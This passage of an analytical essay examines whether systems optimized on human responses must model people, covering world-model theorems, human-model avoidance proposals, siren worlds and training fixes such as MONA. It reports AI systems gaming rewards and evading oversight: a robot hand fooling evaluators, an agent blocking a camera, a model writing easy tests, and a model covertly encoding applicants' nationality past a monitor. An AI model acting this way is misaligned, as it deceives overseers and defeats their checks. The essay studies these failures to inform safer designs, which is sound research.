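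Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment new to the doctor's practice. To choose well without experimenting, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed and can cope with changes to any part of the environment. It also covers only decisions whose payoff doesn't depend on how they change the environment, although Ceriscioli and Mohan relaxed that condition in 2025, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026). A headline tester doesn't meet the first assumption, because it can't use information about what has changed. If Upworthy had learned that the next week's visitors would come from a search engine instead of Facebook, its software could only have run the tests again.

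Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment the same and vary the goals. Each goal consists of up to n sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. An observer can then use its choices to estimate P, the probability that a particular action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

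√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 30%, n is 101 and δ is 10%, the error is at most about 7 percentage points.

The method is to make the agent choose between two goals. For example, a chatbot might send flattering messages that each get a reply 30% of the time. An observer asks it to send 100 of them and to aim for either at most k replies or more than k, signalling its choice with its first action. The chance of getting at most 29 replies is 46%, and the chance of getting at most 30 is 55%. An optimal agent chooses the likelier goal, so it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k rises from 29 to 30. The point at which it switches reveals the reply rate, even if the figure of 30% appears nowhere in the software.

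The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent can observe all of it, that its probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the environment or choose partly at random, and reduces the number of goals they have to master. But people still violate the remaining assumptions. A donor who has fallen for a pre-ticked box can't return to the state of never having seen one, and Upworthy's click rates fell over the life of the site.

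The paper's result on myopic agents matters more for headline tests and ordinary feeds. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which is optimal only for goals one step ahead doesn't need a world model, because its choices don't constrain the probabilities of individual outcomes. A site that publishes the vague headline shows only that it ranks that headline above the plain one, since it would make the same choice whether the click rates were 1.1% and 0.7% or 60% and 10%. Engineers do build a predictor of people's responses into an engagement ranker, but the theorem doesn't require one.

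A long-horizon recommender looks further ahead, but it has a single fixed goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either. Chatbots come closest to meeting the theorem's conditions because their users give them countless different goals, but they are not reliably close to optimal at long tasks involving people. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. It shows that an agent's success at suitably chosen goals can guarantee that it has an accurate model of one particular transition, even if its model of everything else is wrong. A system could in principle have learned exactly how guilt affects people who are trying to leave a conversation, and very little else about them.

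### The orchid and the wasp

A bandit with three headlines stores six numbers, the views and clicks of each. If an editor adds a fourth headline, Thompson sampling starts with an estimated click rate of 50%, because it treats all rates as equally likely until it has data. In the invented example, the other three headlines had estimated rates below 2%, and an editor would expect the fourth to do about as well. The algorithm has learned which of the three headlines people click on, but nothing it can apply to another headline.

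Natural selection provides an even clearer example of exploitation without a model. Males of some Australian wasps find females by scent. Some *Chiloglottis* orchids produce the same scent, and males that try to mate with the flowers pick up pollen and carry it to the next plant. The orchid has no nervous system, and nothing in it represents a wasp or a wasp's mistake. Plants whose scent attracted more males left more offspring, and over many generations this was enough to produce the deception.

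Biologists use the term sensory exploitation for signals that evolve to take advantage of a bias the receiver's senses already have. Female platyfish, for instance, prefer males with an artificial "sword" attached to the tail by experimenters, although males of their species don't naturally have one. If some males happened to grow longer tails, the existing preference would favour them. Biologists still disagree about whether the preference or the signal came first in particular species. That dispute doesn't affect the orchid example, because male wasps have an obvious reason to follow the scent of females. Curiosity is likewise useful to readers, even though a vague headline can exploit it.

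Someone who thinks optimization does amount to modelling can reply that the orchid's scent contains information about wasps. A chemist who had never studied these wasps could learn from the flower which scent attracts the males. The reply is correct, but it changes the question from whether there is a model to how much information there is and what form it takes.

### Measuring the information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Thoughts on Human Models*, has used it to describe how much an AI system models people. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, also prefers a scale to a yes-or-no answer. Shah thinks a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task. A good sales system needs a lot of information about people whatever feedback it learns from, while a physics system needs little. The two agreed in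 discussion that feedback on a system's reasoning, as well as its results, adds information about the people who give it. Shah's rough guess was that this makes a large difference for physics and almost none for marketing.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* suggests that mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. It compares ear plugs, which block noise without any information about the sound, with noise-cancelling headphones, which detect the sound and play an inverted copy. A pre-ticked box works like ear plugs, although its design reflects the fact that many donors overlook it. That information entered the design when somebody created the box or decided to keep it, not when a particular donor opened the page. A feed ranker is more like the headphones because it also uses information about the person it acts on.

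The number of bits a process gains about readers can be a misleading measure of whether it models them. The choice of one winner from k headlines carries at most log₂ k bits of information about readers. Upworthy's tests had 4.6 packages on average, so a list of the winners of all 32,487 tests would carry at most about 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes, but it would have no entry for a new headline. The statistical model built by Gligorić and colleagues had only eleven language features, yet its predictions about new headlines were slightly better than chance.

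### A ladder of modelling

It is therefore more useful to ask what a system can predict beyond the responses it has already recorded. This gives a ladder with four rungs:

| What the system contains | What it can deal with | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| An average for each option | Only options it has tried | Upworthy's tests, bandit algorithms, tests of sign-up pages and donation boxes, a casino that keeps its highest-earning slot machines |
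| A predictor of how people in general respond | New options | The reward models for Meta's ads and the robot hand, the classifiers used to design misleading images |
| A predictor for each individual | New people | Engagement-ranked feeds, recommenders, Electronic Arts' matchmaking, the adversary in the choice games |
| A planner that represents people's beliefs and goals | New situations | Possibly some chatbots |

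A system reaches the second rung if it can predict the response to an untried option more accurately than a simple average would. Systems often pass this test only narrowly, as Meta's reward model for ads did. The curve that Vizier fitted to cookie ratings also belongs on this rung, at least for recipes similar to those people had already tasted.

For the third rung, the tester gives the system a short record of someone who was not in its training data. The system passes if its predictions for that person are better than its predictions for an average person. Feeds do this whenever a new user joins. The simulated recommender that learned to polarize people also passes, since its strategy worked on types of user absent from its training. It planned over a whole session, but it doesn't reach the fourth rung because it had no representation of anyone's opinions and couldn't have adjusted if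 told that opposing posts no longer polarized people.

That kind of adjustment is the test for the fourth rung. The tester changes what people know or want, tells the system about the change, and checks whether its behaviour adjusts appropriately before any new scores arrive. Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes much the same ability, so a system that passed reliably across many changes would need something like a causal model of people. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also defines a world model as more than a predictor, since the system must keep an internal estimate of things it can't observe, update the estimate as evidence arrives, and predict how its own actions would change the situation.

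The robot hand clearly fails. If the developers had placed a second camera behind it, the hand would have kept hovering in front of the object until the reward fell. Some language models do better. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested changed its behaviour when fake documents changed its beliefs about its grader, though that grader was a program, not a person. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users treated vulnerable users differently from others. This requires only the third rung, but the chatbots' private notes about those users are weak evidence of a higher one.

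Different parts of one system can be on different rungs, as the robot hand's policy and its reward model were. The rungs also describe only the software, not what the people running it know. The puzzle game's rule for adjusting difficulty predicted nothing, because its designers had already decided whom it should help. A company can therefore understand its customers well even if its software only counts clicks.

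### What a ban or an inspection would catch

A ban using the broad definition of a human model in *Thoughts on Human Models* would cover the upper three rungs. It would prohibit engagement-ranked feeds and reward models trained on ratings. It probably wouldn't prohibit headline tests or simple bandits, though these can also select an exploit. A narrower ban on systems that represent beliefs and goals would allow nearly all the systems in the table. A rule covering the lowest rung would have to forbid keeping whatever gets the best response, which would also stop a cafe from choosing a cookie recipe by asking its customers.

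A ban on finished products that contain a model of people would have another gap. A company could use a detailed predictor of human behaviour to design a sign-up page, then delete the predictor and publish the page. Like the orchid, the page would exploit people without containing any model of them.

Inspectors would face different problems on different rungs. A bandit's counts are easy to read, but to find out why a headline won, an inspector would have to study the headline or ask readers about it. Biologists had a similar problem with the orchid, because the flower alone would not have shown them which chemical mattered. They identified the chemical by separating the flower's compounds and recording which made a male wasp's antennae respond.

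A predictor is easier to test. An inspector could give it two versions of an advertisement, one with a false claim added, and see which gets the higher score. The inspector doesn't need access to the predictor's internal workings, but has to think of the right comparison.

For more general agents, the method of Richens and colleagues can recover a world model from behaviour alone. In a test on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, it recovered the environment's dynamics with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. A conversation with a person has far more possible states. Their theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

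Inspectors can also look inside a system. Richens and Everitt describe a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the model's predictions changed to match. They knew what to look for, though, since an Othello board has 64 squares and each is empty, black or white. Nobody has a comparable list of what a chatbot might represent about its users. In agents built from language models, any world model is hard to inspect because its parts are usually spread across prompts, model weights, stored data, tools and control software, according to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026).

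Garrabrant expects it to be much easier to tell whether a system is thinking about people at all than to tell whether its thoughts about them are manipulative. In a system meant only for physics, any sign of a human model would be a warning. An inspector would learn very little from finding one in a feed or a chatbot, because predicting how people respond is part of their purpose.

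## What the cases imply for AI built without models of humans

Inspecting a system for signs that it models people is useful only if its developers meant to leave such models out. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that more developers should try to leave them out. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures used as proxies for it, such as approving of something or judging that it looks good. A human model captures the procedures, so a system that learns one may get better at winning approval without getting better at giving people what they want.

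Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The developers first run it on data from invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and measurements. Suppose 20 in every 100 designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They then approve 18 good designs and 8 bad ones, so an approved design has a 69% chance of being good. If the system has learned what reviewers like, and 60% of its bad designs get through, the chance falls to 27%. The developers have then lost what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. They compare the system to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject.

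They also argue that modelling people is very close to manipulating them, so a small bug could turn one into the other. If a programming error reverses a system's objective, they would rather the objective concerned puzzles than human preferences. One critic asked whether a police analyst who predicts which crimes will be solved is therefore close to planning the perfect crime. This is a fair objection to the claim about bugs, at least for narrow predictors. Garrabrant has since explained that his main worry is that overseers couldn't tell modelling from manipulation, rather than that systems will slip from one into the other.

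Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models doesn't make audits fully independent. When auditors reject a flawed design, the developers debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours designs that fool the auditors. They call this outer-loop pressure. They worry much more about in-loop pressure, which is selection for human approval inside the training process, because it acts more often.

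### The argument from the cases

Someone who doubts the proposal could use the searches that misled people to argue as follows:

1. Where people's responses were the score, the search found or kept exploits.
2. The search needed no human model to do so.
3. Developers who leave out human models will still choose systems by how people respond to them.
4. Leaving out human models therefore doesn't remove manipulation.

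Searches scored on people's responses also favoured simpler headlines at *The Washington Post* and better cookies at Google, so they don't always produce exploits. Nor can a collection of cases chosen because they involve manipulation show how common manipulation is. But the argument depends only on searches selecting exploits when they are available and score well, and the weekly donation box and the robot hand are good evidence of that.

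The weakest claim is that no human model was needed. In most cases, either people thought of the trick or the software relied on something trained on people's responses or labels. The clearest discovery without much of a model is the recommender that learned from six counts to polarize its users, but those users were simulated. Headline tests and casino takings show that a search with no human model can keep an exploit that somebody has supplied, which is a smaller achievement than finding one.

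Kumar and Garrabrant define human models broadly enough to include reward models. The robot hand and the chatbots trained on ratings are therefore examples of what they warn about, and are hardly evidence against their proposal. They also suggest replacing human feedback with an independent algorithm where possible, so a developer who followed the proposal would not just delete the model and keep the same score.

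People's responses will still affect which systems survive, since somebody has to decide whether to build the transit system. The argument is therefore strongest against the outer loop, which Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded was a problem. How much it damages their proposal depends on how strong this selection pressure can get.

### Rejecting systems and searching among them

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a reason to think that rejecting systems that fail a test distorts the result less than training systems to pass it. Suppose developers have many ideas for training an AI, and 10% would produce an aligned AI, one that does what the developers intend. They also have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail, but any misaligned AI could pass if it were changed slightly.

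If the developers train the AI to pass the test, training will probably just make the slight change, and the chance that the AI is aligned will still be about 10%. If they instead save the test for the end, discard any AI that fails and start again with another idea, the chance that an AI that passes is aligned rises to 50%, because 9 aligned and 9 misaligned AIs pass out of every 100. The developers would have to train between five and six AIs on average to get one that passes.

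A donor who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker faces the same choice. Asking strangers to translate a phrase works fairly well as a test, but not if the donor advertises the phrase and the prize on a poster, because anyone can then look up the translation.

The outer loop that Kumar and Garrabrant describe falls between these two methods, because developers who find a flaw usually debug the system instead of starting again. If the repair removes only what the auditors noticed, it does the same harm as training on the test. The 50% figure also depends on how many of the ideas work and how well the test distinguishes aligned AIs from misaligned ones. If only 1% of the ideas work and aligned AIs are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, an AI that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The ideas may also all fail for the same reason, and then starting again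 won't help.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training scores already contain many rough indicators of alignment. Developers can't keep all of them out of training, so they have to choose which to train on and which to hold back for measurement.

An outer loop can also run often enough to affect a system's behavior. Population-based training, the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied, brought out an incentive to change users that the learners' own training had hidden. An annual review by a city's engineers would apply far less pressure.

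The number of options searched also matters. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagines people inspecting possible futures and choosing the one that looks best. An evil superintelligence could design a "siren world" for them, which is irresistible on inspection but has terrible suffering hidden where nobody will look. Armstrong argues that this can happen without the superintelligence. If such a world is possible, a search through every possible world will reach it, even though nobody designed it to deceive. More often the search will pick what he calls a marketing world, which has no hidden evil, but everything else in it has been sacrificed to making a good impression. Its people might, for example, spend all day announcing how happy they are in case someone is watching, which really happy people don't do.

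The same thing could happen to city officials who choose among transit designs from an AI with no model of people. Suppose one design in 10,000 is good, and one in a million is a siren, a bad design that looks better than any good one.

| Designs searched | Chance of finding a good one | Chance that the best-looking one is a siren |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |
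| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Searching further helps at first and then does harm. Officials who instead took the first design that looked good enough would end up with a siren only about 1% of the time, however many designs were available. Armstrong favours rules of this kind, or searches among a limited set of realistic options. He thinks it would probably be safe to search the roughly 33 million possible futures that 25 yes-or-no decisions lead to, provided none of the decisions brings in a system built to pass the inspection. This assumes sirens are much rarer than in the table, and nobody knows how rare they are.

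Officials can't inspect a million transit designs. A search that large needs either a crowd of people who each judge a few options, as Upworthy had, or a learned predictor of approval. The predictor would be a human model, so a developer who leaves out human models and relies on a few expert auditors also limits how far the search can go. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that the outer loop is weaker.

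### What ignorance of people prevents

Defenders of the proposal can also point out that the tricks found or kept by blind search were mostly crude and suited to crowds, and that the weaker ones took very many responses to find. A system that knew nothing about people couldn't pick out a vulnerable minority, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did. It would also be unlikely to succeed at a complicated deception if it could approach the person only once.

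Kumar and Garrabrant's more serious worries are about an AI that hides what it is doing, finds a way into secure systems or manipulates the people in charge of it. Such an AI would have to anticipate particular people's mistakes without practising on them first.

This is a good reason to keep considering the proposal for systems that work on science or engineering and seldom deal with people. It is less reassuring for systems that deal with large numbers of people. The weekly donation box was a very crude form of manipulation, and it still brought in tens of millions of dollars.

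The AI also has to stay ignorant of people for this approach to keep working. Rohin Shah expects that a very capable system with goals of its own might want more resources, and would then have a reason to learn about the people who control them, which it might do quickly. He therefore thinks leaving out models of humans would reduce the danger from AI somewhat smarter than humans, but he trusts the approach much less for AI that is far smarter. Garrabrant doesn't want to rely on it forever either, since at some point AI would have to take account of what people value.

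### Shah's case for human oversight

Shah agrees that knowing about people makes manipulation easier, but one of his objections is that this knowledge also makes a system useful. Developers have to pick the behaviour they want from a huge number of possibilities, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. Twenty bits would narrow a million behaviours down to about one. Shah argues that a system with enough bits to be very useful understands people well, however it got the information.

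A developer who withheld that information would therefore lose to competitors who didn't. In Shah's view, research on avoiding human models matters mainly if the world coordinates strongly, or if one developer gets so far ahead that it can accept a less useful system. Kumar and Garrabrant had themselves listed usefulness and competition among the difficulties. They also suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to model people than one trained on human text and video. Chatbot developers have since trained their models on vast amounts of human text, roughly as one would expect from Shah's argument.

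Shah also doubts that the audits could be as independent as they sound. A transit design that suits people reflects information about their preferences, so a system that reliably produces such designs has at least a rudimentary model of humans. He thinks a good training method would reduce the risk far more than an independent audit.

Shah thinks a system's task determines how much it models people more than the source of its feedback does, so he would like developers to direct AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Most of the searches that misled people fit this advice, because they were meant to sell something or hold people's attention. The robot hand fits less well, because its task of grasping an object has nothing to do with psychology, and human feedback alone was enough to produce the deception. Shah could fairly answer that the hand learned almost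 nothing about people, but it was still able to deceive them with that little knowledge.

Shah also argues that human oversight may be worth the information it leaks. Checking a system's reasoning reveals more about the people who check it, but it also lets them catch bad reasoning early. Without this oversight, the system has to discover how to reason by trial and error, and its methods may be alien and hard to follow. Garrabrant accepts that this risk is real but replies that it differs in kind from the risk of manipulation, and that researchers should work on both because neither approach looks safe.

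The two disagree most about how well oversight can work. Garrabrant thinks there is a small chance that AI without human models could do enough to get the world through the dangerous period. Shah's rough guess is that a plan in which people and AI assistants together oversee more capable systems is over a hundred times more likely to succeed. The robot hand and the experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained, support Garrabrant's pessimism about people who judge by what they can see in a few minutes. They are weaker evidence about overseers with better tools and more time.

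### Five ways to cut back on human feedback

Some designs fall between these positions, keeping people involved but giving a system less to gain from influencing them. Krueger and colleagues point out that managing a system's incentives can discourage a whole class of strategies, such as those that rely on changing people's preferences, without the designer having to foresee each one. Two of the cases make good tests of such designs: the robot hand that hovered in front of an object, and the simulated recommender that made partisans keener on their own side by showing them opposing posts.

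A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof, so an AI gets no reward for an argument that only looks convincing. A physical test can likewise avoid rewarding a robot for only appearing to succeed. The simulator already recorded the object's position, and a score for lifting the object off the table would have given the hovering hand no reward. The robot might have found a loophole in that score too, but it would not have been rewarded for fooling a person. This design couldn't have helped the recommender, because no instrument measures whether an article was worth reading. Even a puzzle contains some information about the person who set it, and Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that nobody knows how to turn most useful tasks into ones that developers can specify without reference to people.

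Developers can keep people out of training, ask them to judge the system only a few times, and use different people each time so that the process never adapts to one person's blind spots. New auditors wouldn't have revealed what the robot hand was doing, because they would all have watched through the same camera. A second camera used only for audits would have revealed it immediately. For the recommender, auditors could ask a new panel of users, before and after they see the feed, how they feel about the way it changes people's views.

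**Myopic training with approval.** Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training a system myopically and adding an overseer's forecast to the reward for each step. At each step the system chooses the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make the estimate without seeing what the action led to. Shah is the paper's senior author, and the design fits his views, because it relies on human judgement instead of avoiding it.

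One of the experiments resembles the robot hand case. An agent on a small grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box earns a point. With ordinary training over a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With myopic training and good forecasts, it pushed in one box and stopped. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. The myopic version scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

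In a third experiment, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them from the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that using nationality would improve the score. Ordinary training taught the model to describe applicants of some nationalities more negatively, which passed the information on without alerting a monitor. The myopic version didn't learn to do this, except when the researchers based approval on how another copy of the model actually decided. To prevent this behavior, approval has to depend on whether a plan seems good in advance.

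This training probably wouldn't have fixed the robot hand. The agent on the grid blocks the camera to gain later, whereas the hand won approval at the moment it blocked the view. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent exploits that take a single step, and give sycophantic chatbots as an example. They also prove that the system still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action.

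The recommender would have changed more. Showing a left-wing user a right-wing post loses clicks now and gains them only later, so a myopic system would have no reason to do it unless an overseer recommended it. The drawback is that the system can't learn good long-term strategies that its overseers fail to recognize, such as the AlphaGo move that at first baffled top Go players. For this reason the researchers advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025. Richard Ngo had earlier objected that a system trained to be myopic may still learn to plan ahead.

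*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes letting a system look far ahead but giving it no credit for results it gets by changing people. The designers first label part of the world "delicate", such as a user's political views. They then score each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

In the earlier invented example, holding the user's tastes at their starting point cuts the score for ten provocative items from 8.4 clicks to 3.0. Ten balanced items still score 5.0, so maximizing the score no longer favors provocative items. Similarly, the polarizing recommender would not be rewarded for the extra clicks that followed an opposing post.

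In a version of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, this kind of scoring slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, because even random recommendations changed the simulated users. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. If the articles that most interest someone also happen to radicalize them, a recommender will radicalize them even with no incentive to do so.

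The method doesn't suit the robot hand. The delicate part there would be the evaluators' belief about whether the hand was holding the object. But a real grasp could earn a reward only through that belief, so the robot would learn nothing from a score that ignored the hand's effect on the belief. For a recommender, the method needs an estimate of how each person's tastes would have developed without the recommender's influence. That requires a more detailed human model than most recommenders have, which is the opposite of what Kumar and Garrabrant propose.

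In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information*, Paul Christiano, who led the research on learning from comparisons, asks whether developers could encourage an AI to answer questions honestly by telling it as little as possible about people. An AI trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly, and those predictions would score at least as well.

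Christiano mostly rejects the idea of keeping an AI ignorant of human psychology. He argues that anything people have made reveals something about how they think, and that training an AI on their answers reveals more. The developers would be relying on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from an increasingly capable system, which he calls "security through obscurity". It would also be hard to check that the AI had not learned those facts. A program that searched the AI for them would have to be unable to learn them for itself, or nobody could tell whether they had come from the AI or the program. Christiano would rather find methods that work even if the AI understands people well, though he might return to this approach if the others failed.

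Hiding information about people from the robot hand's policy would have changed nothing, because the policy had none. Hiding the record of each user's clicks from the recommender would have prevented its strategy, because it would not have known which posts were the opposing ones. But it would also have prevented the recommender from choosing articles to suit each user.
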